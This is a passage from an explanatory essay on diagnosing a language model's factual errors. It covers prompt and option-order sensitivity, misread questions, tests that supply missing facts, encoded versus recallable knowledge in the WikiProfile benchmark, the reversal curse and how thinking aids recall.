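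Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, also found that some prompt changes affect a model's answers much more than others. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three multiple-choice benchmarks with fixed answers. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. This share averaged 0.938 when they paraphrased the instructions, 0.873 when they changed the layout, 0.827 when they replaced the option labels and 0.485 when they reordered the options.

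The last figure may exaggerate the problem. The researchers say they converted substituted labels back to the original letters, but they don't clearly say whether they did the same for reordered options. If they compared only letters, a model that always chose "Oasis" would look inconsistent when Oasis moved from B to C. This uncertainty doesn't affect the results for paraphrases and labels, which agree fairly well with those from the hand-marked answers.

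A model can also be unstable when its answer doesn't change. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They masked words in the question to estimate how much each combination of words, such as "lay" and "eggs", contributed to the score log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of the correct token. They then made trivial changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

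This doesn't contradict Hua and colleagues, who judged written answers rather than the probability of one token. But it is a reason to try more than one alternative template, since the next may produce a different answer. Models were less sensitive to the template when they were larger, had been trained to follow instructions, or were given worked examples in the prompt.

### Changing the options or removing them

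An evaluator can test whether a model favors a particular position in a multiple-choice question by rotating the options. With four options, a model that always picks the second one will be right in exactly one of the four rotations. A model that guesses at random each time has a 1 in 256 chance of being right in all four. If the model picks "Oasis" in every rotation, position doesn't explain its answer, but it may still be choosing the most famous name on the list.

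Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a model's answers. Nowak and colleagues made 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" one, so a model should score about 25%. They put five solved examples in the prompt and placed the correct answer in the same position in the examples and the test question. Some of the 13 open models they tested scored over 95% by following the pattern, and none averaged below 40%. On a real benchmark, such a model could follow a pattern in the examples and give a wrong answer even when it knows the right one.

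Their remedy is to replace the letters with identical dashes, have the model write out its chosen answer in full, and use a program to find the option closest in meaning. Across five real benchmarks, this cut the variance in accuracy between option orders to about a third on average. On the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, it made almost no difference overall. In one of their examples, Gemma 3 12B reasoned to the right answer on an ARC question but gave the wrong letter. With dashes, its answer matched its reasoning.

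Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, counted errors of this kind. They gave five models from 2024 or earlier the same problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and people marked the reasoning separately from the final choice. On 300 arithmetic problems where the correct option was "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly 80% of the time but picked that option only 17% of the time. Some models kept recalculating to reach one of the listed numbers. GPT-4o picked "Something else" 98% of the time, so stronger models may no longer have this fault.

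A model can get a true-or-false question right without knowing the answer. In the same study, Gemma 7B was correct on 98% of true-or-false arithmetic questions when the answer was "true" and on 10% when it was "false", evidently because it nearly always answered "true". An evaluator who uses a true-or-false version of the Oasis question should therefore ask about Happy Mondays as well.

Removing the options is the most informative change. If a model picks "Happy Mondays" from a list but writes the correct answer, "Oasis", when asked the open question, it probably recalled the fact, and something about the list or the letters caused the slip. Picking "Oasis" from the list but failing the open question is weaker evidence that the model knows the fact, because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it and a lucky guess is much more likely with a list. If the model fails under every template,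 order and format tried, the format is unlikely to be the cause, but the model may still have misread the question.

A single success among many attempts is also weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Suppose a model doesn't know the fact and guesses independently under each of 12 templates. On a four-option question, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.75¹², or about 97%. Even on an open question with a guess rate of 0.02, the chance is about 21.5%. The evaluator should therefore choose the templates in advance, report how many produced the right answer, and compare that number with the model's results on questions it could only guess at.

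### API and chatbot results

Most benchmark scores come from a model's API, the interface other programs use to send it text, but most people use the same model through a chatbot, where the company adds hidden instructions and sometimes tools. Wang and colleagues tested seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks, sending identical prompts through the API and the chatbot five times each. They turned off web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it.

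Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API than through the chatbots. The gap reached 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API prompts barely reduced the differences. The companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chatbot, so part of the gap may come from different parameters.

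Rankings carried over very well between chatbot and API on the one plain test of factual knowledge, a sample of 200 questions from *AA-Omniscience*, with a correlation of 0.96. But the systems' scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, which makes them easy to rank. Individual answers were less dependable. Gemini 3 Flash Thinking's repeated runs on these questions agreed with each other 7.4 percentage points less often in the chatbot than through the API.

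A chatbot's wrong answer is weak evidence about the facts stored in the model behind the API, and so is a right answer if the chatbot could search the web. An evaluator who has only a chatbot's wrong answer to the Oasis question should repeat the question through the API with search turned off, and report which version of the model answered.

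## Checking whether the model answered the question that was asked

A model misreads a question when it answers a different question from the one the item's author meant. For example, it might interpret the Oasis question as being about the Sheffield club and answer "the Clash". The usual sign of a misreading is a wrong answer that would be right for a similar question. If the evaluator can identify that question, they can test the explanation.

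### Ways of misreading a question

Some questions have more than one reasonable reading. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a benchmark question whose reference answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, a club that has played in England's second division, which is called the Championship. The question doesn't specify which championship, what counts as rich, or when. Other questions leave out something essential ("what's the capital?") or use a name with several meanings, such as "the Giants", which could be a football or a baseball team.

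Huang and colleagues used a small open model to find questions with more than one reading, and it flagged 16% of the questions in the TriviaQA benchmark and 53% of those in FRAMES. These figures are rough, because the model agreed with expert labels only 77% of the time. Repeated runs that give different answers, each correct on one reading, are a sign of ambiguity. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), which uses underspecified questions about finance, computes a reference answer for each reading and scores the basis stated in the model's answer. An evaluator can do the same for a factual question, preferably listing the readings before looking at the response.

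A model may also confuse two things with similar names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points out that "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and that one rugby team goes by both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". In *Who Gets Named* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer 66 of 105 Irish queries until it had clarification. Three other models answered, and some of their answers were about Ohio, presumably because Ohio also has a Dublin. Extra details in an answer often reveal this kind of mistake. If a model answers "the Clash, in 1976", it is evidently referring to the Sheffield club.

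Missing a single word can reverse the meaning of a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Few people would ask such a question, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error, so the rates may be lower for more natural negations.

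The models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues found that when a question is negated, the models suppress the original answer and promote a default answer of the same type, such as Paris, but the suppression can be too weak if the original answer is strongly favoured. Wrongly answering "Madrid" to the negated question is therefore partly a result of the model knowing the capital of Spain well.

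Familiarity with a well-known question causes a similar error when someone alters it. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions, while people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. A model that could recite more of a riddle from its opening words was less likely to answer the altered version correctly.

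None of these models reasoned before answering, but reasoning doesn't always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a model that was asked about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits. It dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, concluded that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and solved the famous rabbit-breeding puzzle instead. A model not trained to reason this way gave the right answer. A wrong answer that fits the famous version of a question suggests that the model answered that version instead. For example, if an item asked which band played their last gig at the Boardwalk, a model that said "Oasis" might be answering the more familiar question of which band played their first gig there.

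The last kind of misreading is accepting a false premise. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, and a GPT-3 model was misled by 72% of questions like this. Current models still have some trouble with misleading questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) asked how a speech shows Othello's jealous suspicions of Desdemona, though he gives the speech before he has any suspicions. On the 20 questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording, 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 25.4%, their lowest score in any of 27 categories. Those questions also require literary or linguistic analysis, so the low score isn't all due to misreading.

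If a benchmark asks who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, it may expect the model to point out that the church is in Barcelona. A model that answers "Antoni Gaudí" is then marked wrong even if it knows where the church is. An evaluator can recognize this kind of error by checking whether the answer would be right with the premise corrected. To find out whether the model knows the city, the evaluator can ask which city the church is in.

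A model can misread a question because it doesn't know the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists judged a system's answers to questions in their own fields, and several observed that interpreting a question correctly often required domain knowledge that the system lacked. A model that has never encountered the Manchester Boardwalk can only take "the Boardwalk" to mean the club in Sheffield, so it both misreads the question and doesn't know the fact.

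### Restating the question

The simplest way to test how the model interpreted the question is to give it the original question in a new run and ask it to restate the question without answering it. The restatement should identify each person or place, list the conditions an answer must meet, and state any assumptions in the question. The evaluator repeats this a few times and compares the restatements with what the question's author meant.

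If a model is asked to restate the question and its restatement changes the meaning, this identifies the misreading. A correct restatement is weaker evidence that the model answered the right question, because it may read more carefully when restating a question than when answering it. The restatement should also come from a separate run, since restating the question before answering it may correct the error that the evaluator is trying to find.

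Restating the question won't correct a misreading if the model doesn't know the intended meaning. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied words that a document uses in a special sense, such as a contract that uses "Trademarks" only for the names in one of its exhibits. On 761 questions about the vocabulary of an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70% without the definitions, 71% when it first explained each term from its own knowledge, and 97% with the source's definitions. An evaluator could still read the model's own explanations to see which meaning it had used.

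These misreadings also tend to recur when the model is asked again. The model first got 229 questions wrong, and on 93 of them it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples.

When questions have false premises, the evaluator can add a warning to the instructions. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) warned models that some questions would have something wrong with them and told them to answer "wrong" to those, such as one that called Snoopy a cat. If a model accepts a premise without the warning but rejects it with the warning, it probably knew the relevant fact both times. The evaluator should also include questions with true premises, since the warning may make a model reject every question.

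### Removing the ambiguity

If a question has several readings, the evaluator can add the missing detail and ask again: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester?" A correct answer to the clarified question suggests that the original wording caused the error.

Huang and colleagues did this on a large scale, using one model to rewrite the underspecified questions and another to answer them. The answer keys stayed the same. GPT-4o's score, based on word overlap between its answer and the key, rose by 8 to 20 points on four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9 to 11 points on three of them and lost about 2 on TriviaQA, whose quiz questions are usually complete already.

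The researchers describe these gains as an upper bound, because the model that rewrote the questions had seen the correct answers. They checked that the new wording shared few words with the answers, but a question can hint at its answer without sharing any. "Which band with two Gallagher brothers played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" nearly gives away the answer without containing the word "Oasis". A safer method is to have someone rewrite the question who knows which reading its author intended but hasn't seen the answer key.

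Even "in Manchester" is a clue, since it suggests the city's most famous bands. The evaluator should also ask the clarified question about another Manchester club, to see whether the model still answers "Oasis".

### Changing one word

A contrast test changes one word that should change the answer, as in Yoon and colleagues' pairs with and without "not". For the Oasis question, the evaluator could replace "Manchester" with "Sheffield" in the clarified version, or "first" with "last". If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the word.

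The model may also be giving its usual guess to both questions because it knows neither answer. The test is therefore most informative when the evaluator has already used another wording to show that the model knows the answer to the altered question. If a model can say that the Clash first played at the Black Swan in Sheffield, later renamed the Boardwalk, and still answers "Happy Mondays" for both cities, it may not be using the city. Or it may not connect the club's two names, so the evaluator should check that separately.

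When a model changes its answer after an edit, that change needs a comparison too, because the model may react to any edit. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of logic problems, compared edits that change the correct answer with edits that don't, and counted how often models wrongly kept the original answer. On one of its datasets, every model except Qwen did this to some degree. But Qwen's accuracy also fell sharply on the edits that change the correct answer, so it may have abandoned the old answer without being able to work out the new one. The contrast test is stricter than Harding and Sharadin's test for trying because it also requires the new answer to be right.

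### Supplying the missing fact

The last test puts the fact into the prompt. If the model answered wrongly only because it lacked the fact or couldn't recall it, it should now answer correctly. If it still answers wrongly, there must be another cause, and the evaluator should look for a misreading, an error in reasoning or a fault in the format.

If the model answers correctly after text is added to the question, it may still have lacked the fact or failed to recall it the first time, but the new answer doesn't establish either. The added text may have cleared up a misreading, as Wu and Xiao's definitions did, or it may have given the answer away. The model may also have just done better on a second attempt.

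When a question asks about a single fact, giving the model that fact usually gives it the answer. A model that had never heard of Oasis could read "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk in Manchester" and copy the band's name, so a correct answer would be almost no evidence of what it had stored. But if it still answered "Happy Mondays", ignorance alone could not explain the error.

An evaluator who wants to test only how the model reads the question can invent a band and a club, state that the band first played there, and ask the question using the same template. A right answer then can't come from memory, but a wrong one is harder to interpret, because *MemoReason* (2026) found that models often reason less accurately about a document when its real names are replaced with made-up ones.

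The test can show more when the answer depends on both a fact and a judgement. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions of this kind. Each shows a molecule or reaction and asks which of four visible features best explains an observed effect, such as a compound's durability. A model has to see the structure correctly, know the relevant chemistry, and decide which feature matters most.

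On 600 of the questions, GPT-5.4 made 140 errors and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, made 300. A chemist read the models' reasoning and sorted the errors into three kinds. In a perception error, the model misread the picture. In a knowledge gap, it lacked the knowledge of chemistry that links a feature to the effect. In an attribution error, it read the picture correctly and had the relevant knowledge but chose the wrong feature as the main cause.

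The researchers then asked each of these questions again under four conditions: unchanged, with a description of the structure, with the relevant chemistry, and with both. They asked each question three times per condition and took the majority answer. To avoid pointing to the right option, they wrote a similarly detailed statement for each of the four answer options and didn't rank them. The table gives the share of errors that became correct answers.

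| Model and type of error | Errors | Unchanged | Structure | Chemistry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, perception | 10 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4, knowledge gap | 30 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4, attribution | 100 | 14.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, perception | 60 | 15.0% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, knowledge gap | 90 | 13.3% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
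| Qwen3-VL-8B, attribution | 150 | 12.0% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

Supplying the chemistry corrected 21 of GPT-5.4's 30 knowledge gaps and 59 of Qwen's 90, while the unchanged rerun corrected 5 and 12. Supplying the chemistry had no significant effect on the other two kinds of error. This is good evidence that the statements didn't give the answers away, since that would have corrected the attribution errors too. The extra text didn't do general harm either, since accuracy on 100 control questions that both models had originally answered correctly was the same with the chemistry supplied as on the unchanged rerun.

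The design needs the unchanged rerun as a baseline, because without it some lucky answers would have looked like effects of the supplied chemistry. Three independent blind guesses among four options produce a correct majority 15.6% of the time, and the reruns corrected 12% to 20% of the errors.

An individual correction is still weaker evidence of a knowledge gap than the averages suggest. When given the chemistry, GPT-5.4 corrected 39 errors, of which 21 had been labelled as knowledge gaps, 16 as attribution errors and 2 as perception errors. If the labels are right, knowledge gaps made up 54% of the corrected errors, compared with 21% of all its errors, but nearly half of the corrected errors had other causes. Of the 101 errors that remained, only 9 had been labelled as knowledge gaps. Even for the 21, the experiment can't show whether the chemistry was absent from the model's parameters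 or present but not recalled.

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) supplied whole web pages instead of short statements. The researchers gave ten models a search tool and asked them 4,097 questions about public services in Australia, Canada and the United States. Each question had eight options, and an answer counted as correct only if the model chose all the correct options and no others. Whenever a model failed, the researchers reran the question with search turned off and the official source page in the prompt. If the answer was still wrong, they classed the error as a comprehension failure. If it was right, they checked the log of the original run to see whether the model had not searched, had searched without finding the page, or had found the page and still answered wrongly.

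Comprehension failures made up only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's errors. Lucky guesses can't explain many of the corrections, because a model choosing at random among all possible sets of options would be right once in 255 tries. However, the procedure doesn't include rerunning the question unchanged, so it can't separate the effect of the page from ordinary variation between runs. It also can't show whether the model already knew the answer, because the page contains it.

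Liu and colleagues attribute 72.1% of the errors to models not searching or not finding the page, rather than to gaps in the knowledge stored in their parameters. That contrast doesn't hold for closed-book questions, because a model that doesn't search relies on its parameters, and a gap in them would cause this kind of error.

Supplied text can also turn right answers into wrong ones. When Wu and Xiao gave GPT-5.6 Terra the definitions from real contracts, it corrected 163 of its 320 errors but gave wrong answers to 83 questions it had answered correctly before. An evaluator should therefore include some questions the model has already answered correctly, as Chen and colleagues did.

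### Reading the cause from the model's reasoning

Judging what went wrong by reading the model's thinking, instead of running these tests, is risky, as one of the comprehension failures in *CIVI* shows. The question was about when a child at secondary school can still qualify for Australia's Child Care Subsidy. According to the source page, a child who needs supervision qualifies at 13 or under, or from 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated both conditions correctly. It then chose the option about disability and another covering any child from 13 to 18 who needs supervision, but left out "13 or under". Its explanation shows that it had the information, but not why it chose the wrong option.

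The text a model writes may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models sometimes solved school mathematics problems when given no reasoning to build on. They may have remembered the answers or worked them out internally, but either way they did not need to write out the steps.

Inferring the cause from the final answer is even harder. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) contains a prompt that gives a model the question, the correct answer and other models' outputs, and asks it to label each error as a knowledge gap, a misinterpretation, a reasoning error or unknown. A knowledge gap means the answering model lacked the knowledge, and a reasoning error means it had the knowledge but misapplied it. If the output is only "Happy Mondays", the error could be either.

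In *Can LLMs understand Math?*, Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025) showed models the correct solutions to problems they had got wrong and asked them to explain their mistakes. They grouped the explanations under labels such as "complete misunderstanding" and had another model apply the labels to each step. Most of its labels matched human ones on 105 examples. But a model that has just seen the right solution can give a plausible explanation of its mistake even if the explanation is false. People who read the same solution may find the same explanation plausible, so their agreement doesn't show that the explanation identifies the cause.

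In *ChemExplain*, three experts independently relabelled all 850 errors made by the three models in its error analysis, and they agreed in 96.5% of cases. The experiment that supplied the models with the chemistry supports these labels on average. But of the errors labelled as knowledge gaps, 9 of GPT-5.4's 30 and 31 of Qwen's 90 remained after the models received the chemistry, so lacking it can't have been the whole cause of those errors.

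Written reasoning is more useful for choosing which test to run. If the model's reasoning places the Boardwalk in Sheffield, the evaluator should add "in Manchester" and ask again. If the reasoning describes the right club but ends with Happy Mondays as a guess, the model has probably understood the question, and the evaluator can ask for the same fact another way.

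## Asking for the same fact in other ways

A model that interpreted the question correctly and still answered "Happy Mondays" may contain the fact but have failed to retrieve it. The evaluator can test for this by asking again with a cue, with the question reversed, in another language, or with space to reason before answering. If the model then produces "Oasis", and the new prompt neither gave the answer away nor made a lucky guess likely, the model already contained the fact when it answered wrongly.

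### Availability and accessibility

Psychologists developed this kind of test on people. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played recorded lists of words to 929 high-school students. Each list named a category before the word or words that belonged to it, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", and the students had to remember only the words. Half of them then wrote down the words they could recall without any prompts, and the other half did so on sheets that listed the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students with the names recalled about 35 words on average and students without them about 16.

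Both groups had heard the same recording under the same conditions, so on average they had stored the same words. Many of the words that only the cued students produced must have been in the other students' memories too, but those students could not recall them. Tulving and Pearlstone called information available if it is in memory and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They concluded that nobody can infer what is available from what is accessible. When the uncued students got the category names on a second test, they recalled more words on eight of the nine lists.

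A category name can also help someone guess. A student who has forgotten "cow" might still write it under "four-footed animals". Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing helped on the list with the smallest significant difference between cued and uncued students. The cued students wrote 3.1 more words on average than the uncued and got 1.7 more right. Based on how often people name these words when given only the category, guessing would account for about 0.16 of the 1.7. An evaluator who gives a model a cue needs a similar estimate.

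### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to draw the same distinction for language models. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each. They gave the tasks to 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, with and without thinking, and collected eight responses per task, about 4.5 million in all.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The Wikipedia article names the band first and Paterson later. A direct question asks for whatever the article mentions later, in this case the bassist, and a reverse question asks for the band. Each question has two wordings, one close to the article's and one conversational, which makes four questions. Four more tasks present these questions as multiple choice.

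The remaining two tasks test whether the model encodes the fact. In the first, the model is given the article's text up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. In the second, a question about the bassist replaces the last, unfinished sentence. Both tasks give the model roughly the context in which the fact appeared during training, without showing it the answer.

For each task *q*, the grade *g(q)* is the number of correct responses divided by the number marked either correct or incorrect. The definitions are then

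encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks,

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions.

Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without letting the model think, because it might otherwise work out an answer it hasn't stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, and use the results to sort the facts into five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

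| Profile | Meaning | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
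| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95–98% of the facts, yet they fail to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits the strongest models' accuracy. Larger size seems to help mainly with storage. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so models probably encode a smaller share of facts from obscure sources.

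### How much the definitions contribute

The size of the gap depends heavily on the definitions. A model has to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact, but all four questions to know it. Suppose a model passes every task of either kind 90% of the time, independently of the others. A short calculation, which the paper doesn't make, then gives

encoded: 1 − 0.1² = 99%,

known: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

A third of this imaginary model's facts would be encoded but not known, even though the questions are no harder for it than the encoding tasks. GPT-5's actual figures without thinking are 95% and 62%. So the gap alone doesn't show that GPT-5 has special trouble with recall.

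Real tasks are not fully independent, since a model will often pass or fail two wordings of the same question together. The published figures allow a partial check of this overlap. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74%. It would pass all four for about 61% if the two directions were independent, and for 74% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. The actual share is about 65% (61.6 divided by 95.3), so failures in the two directions fall mostly on different facts.

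It follows that GPT-5, without any thinking, passes both wordings in at least one direction for about 92% of the facts it encodes. It answers at least one of the other questions correctly for most of the facts behind the phrase "fails to recall 34% of facts", which sounds as if no ordinary question would work. This weakens the claim about a recall bottleneck but strengthens the case against taking one wrong answer to mean that the model doesn't know the fact.

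The same problem affects the comparison of rare and popular facts. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the encoded facts, it directly knows 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues infer that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall. However, a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, which shrinks the first gap, and as directly known only if it answers all four questions correctly, which widens the second. If every pass were independent, the model's pass rates for popular and rare facts would be 93% and 77% on each encoding task, and 96% and 89% on each question. The gap would then be wider for encoding than for recall. Full independence is an extreme assumption, but the published percentages can't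 rule out partial independence.

Calderon and colleagues do have evidence that the profiles reflect more than the counting rule. The general pattern held when they tried other pass marks, up to 0.99, though these tests kept the difference between "at least one" and "all four". Their stronger evidence is that recovery depends on encoding. In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that are encoded but not directly known, and fewer than 20% of the facts that are not encoded. If the encoding tests detected nothing real, these rates should be about the same.

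The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model often has fewer wrong answers to correct when a fact is encoded. For most of the encoded facts that GPT-5 doesn't know directly, it fails in only one direction, whereas a model that can't complete the original article has probably failed in both. Comparing facts with the same number of failed questions would be a better test. Even so, the difference is large, and the low rate for facts that are not encoded suggests that thinking seldom lets a model guess or derive the answers to all four questions.

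For an evaluator, it is more useful to know how often a fact is encoded given the result of thinking. Of the facts that Gemma 3 27B doesn't know directly, 63% are encoded. The share is about 95% among those it knows with thinking and 58% among those it still doesn't know. For GPT-5, the corresponding shares are 88%, 96% and 75%. Success with thinking is therefore good evidence that a model had stored a Wikipedia fact, while continued failure only moderately lowers the estimated chance that it had.

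Rewording a question without reversing it made little difference on average. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect in 104 comparisons between the article-like and conversational wordings. Individual facts may still have changed from pass to fail, but an evaluator who can do only a few runs should probably try the reverse question before a paraphrase.

### Reversed questions

Berglund and colleagues use the term "reversal curse" for models' difficulty with reversed facts. The Oasis question may be a reversed one. An article about Oasis names the band first and the club later, so a model trained on it should answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" more easily than "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

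In WikiProfile, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. When the questions were multiple choice, the reverse ones were no harder for any model and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that hadn't linked the two items in both directions would do poorly on reverse questions in either format. They think the link is there but the model can't recall it.

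Recognition is weaker evidence for that link than it looks. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can use the direction it learned, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, and do the same for each of the other bands, without having stored a link from the club to the band. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) supports this alternative. In its experiments, training methods overcame the reversal curse, but the internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if the model had stored them separately.

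Some options are also easy to rule out. The reverse question about Paterson asks which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again". A model could discard that option without knowing anything about Scottish music. A model that guesses at random among four options has only about a 3% chance of passing the test by getting more than half of eight responses right, but one that eliminates options or consistently picks the most plausible name could pass more often.

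An evaluator doesn't need to know how the model stores the link to find out whether the fact is absent, because a model that recognises the answer by checking each band in the forward direction has still encoded the fact. In the controlled training experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), reversal failures came mainly from the order in which the text presented the two items, and nearly disappeared when the model saw both orders. Models should therefore have less trouble reversing much-discussed facts, which different writers state in different orders.

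The evaluator also has to check that the reversed question is fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, Oasis played their first gig at one club, but other bands may have played their first gigs there too. WikiProfile's makers had the same problem with a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, and added the director's name so that only one film fitted. Any detail that makes the answer unique also makes it easier to guess. When WikiProfile's makers checked that each pair of questions was valid and not trivial, they dropped 31.5% of the facts remaining at that stage.

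### How thinking helps a model recall

Calderon and colleagues consider three possible explanations for why thinking helps even with a question that takes only one step. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them happens to be right. It might let the model infer the answer, for example from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored.

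Variety can't be the main explanation for models trained to think, because thinking made their right answers more consistent across the eight responses. In the Gemma models, which thought only when prompted, thinking produced at least one right answer on more questions but mostly right answers on fewer. One correct response after "think step by step" is therefore weak evidence that such a model knows the fact, and the evaluator should count how many of several responses are correct.

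In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of thinking in three models that can run with it on or off, so the parameters stayed the same. They asked the models 1,000 questions from *SimpleQA Verified* and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which builds simple questions from fixed patterns. For each question they estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would be right, for *k* up to 100. Thinking raised this chance for every model on both benchmarks, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It didn't help more on questions labelled as complex than on the others, though only about 100 questions had that label.

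They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on *SimpleQA Verified*, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, presumably because the model performs more computation when it has more tokens to process. On *SimpleQA Verified*, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

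The extra correct answers are unusually clean evidence of failed recall. Repeating "Let me think." gives the model no facts, answer options or other clues, so whatever made those answers right must have come from the parameters. Some of them could still be guesses, but the filler adds no new information to guess from.

Filler never did as well as real thinking, and the rest of the gain seems to come from what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the thinking, removed every statement that linked the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question, and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking turned off. The model did considerably better than with filler of the same length, and regained most of the benefit that thinking gave over many samples. For example, it had wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but named Birendra when given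 a list of the first nine kings.

The facts the model produces serve as cues, as the category names did for the students in Toronto. An evaluator can supply such facts directly, but must leave out any that give the answer away, such as the names of the Gallagher brothers. The names of the nine kings also narrow the choice, but the model still has to produce the tenth.

Thinking can also lead a model away from a fact. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in Gemini's thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. If a model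 invents a history for the Boardwalk while thinking and then answers "Happy Mondays", the evaluator should look at the other samples before counting the question as one the model fails with thinking.

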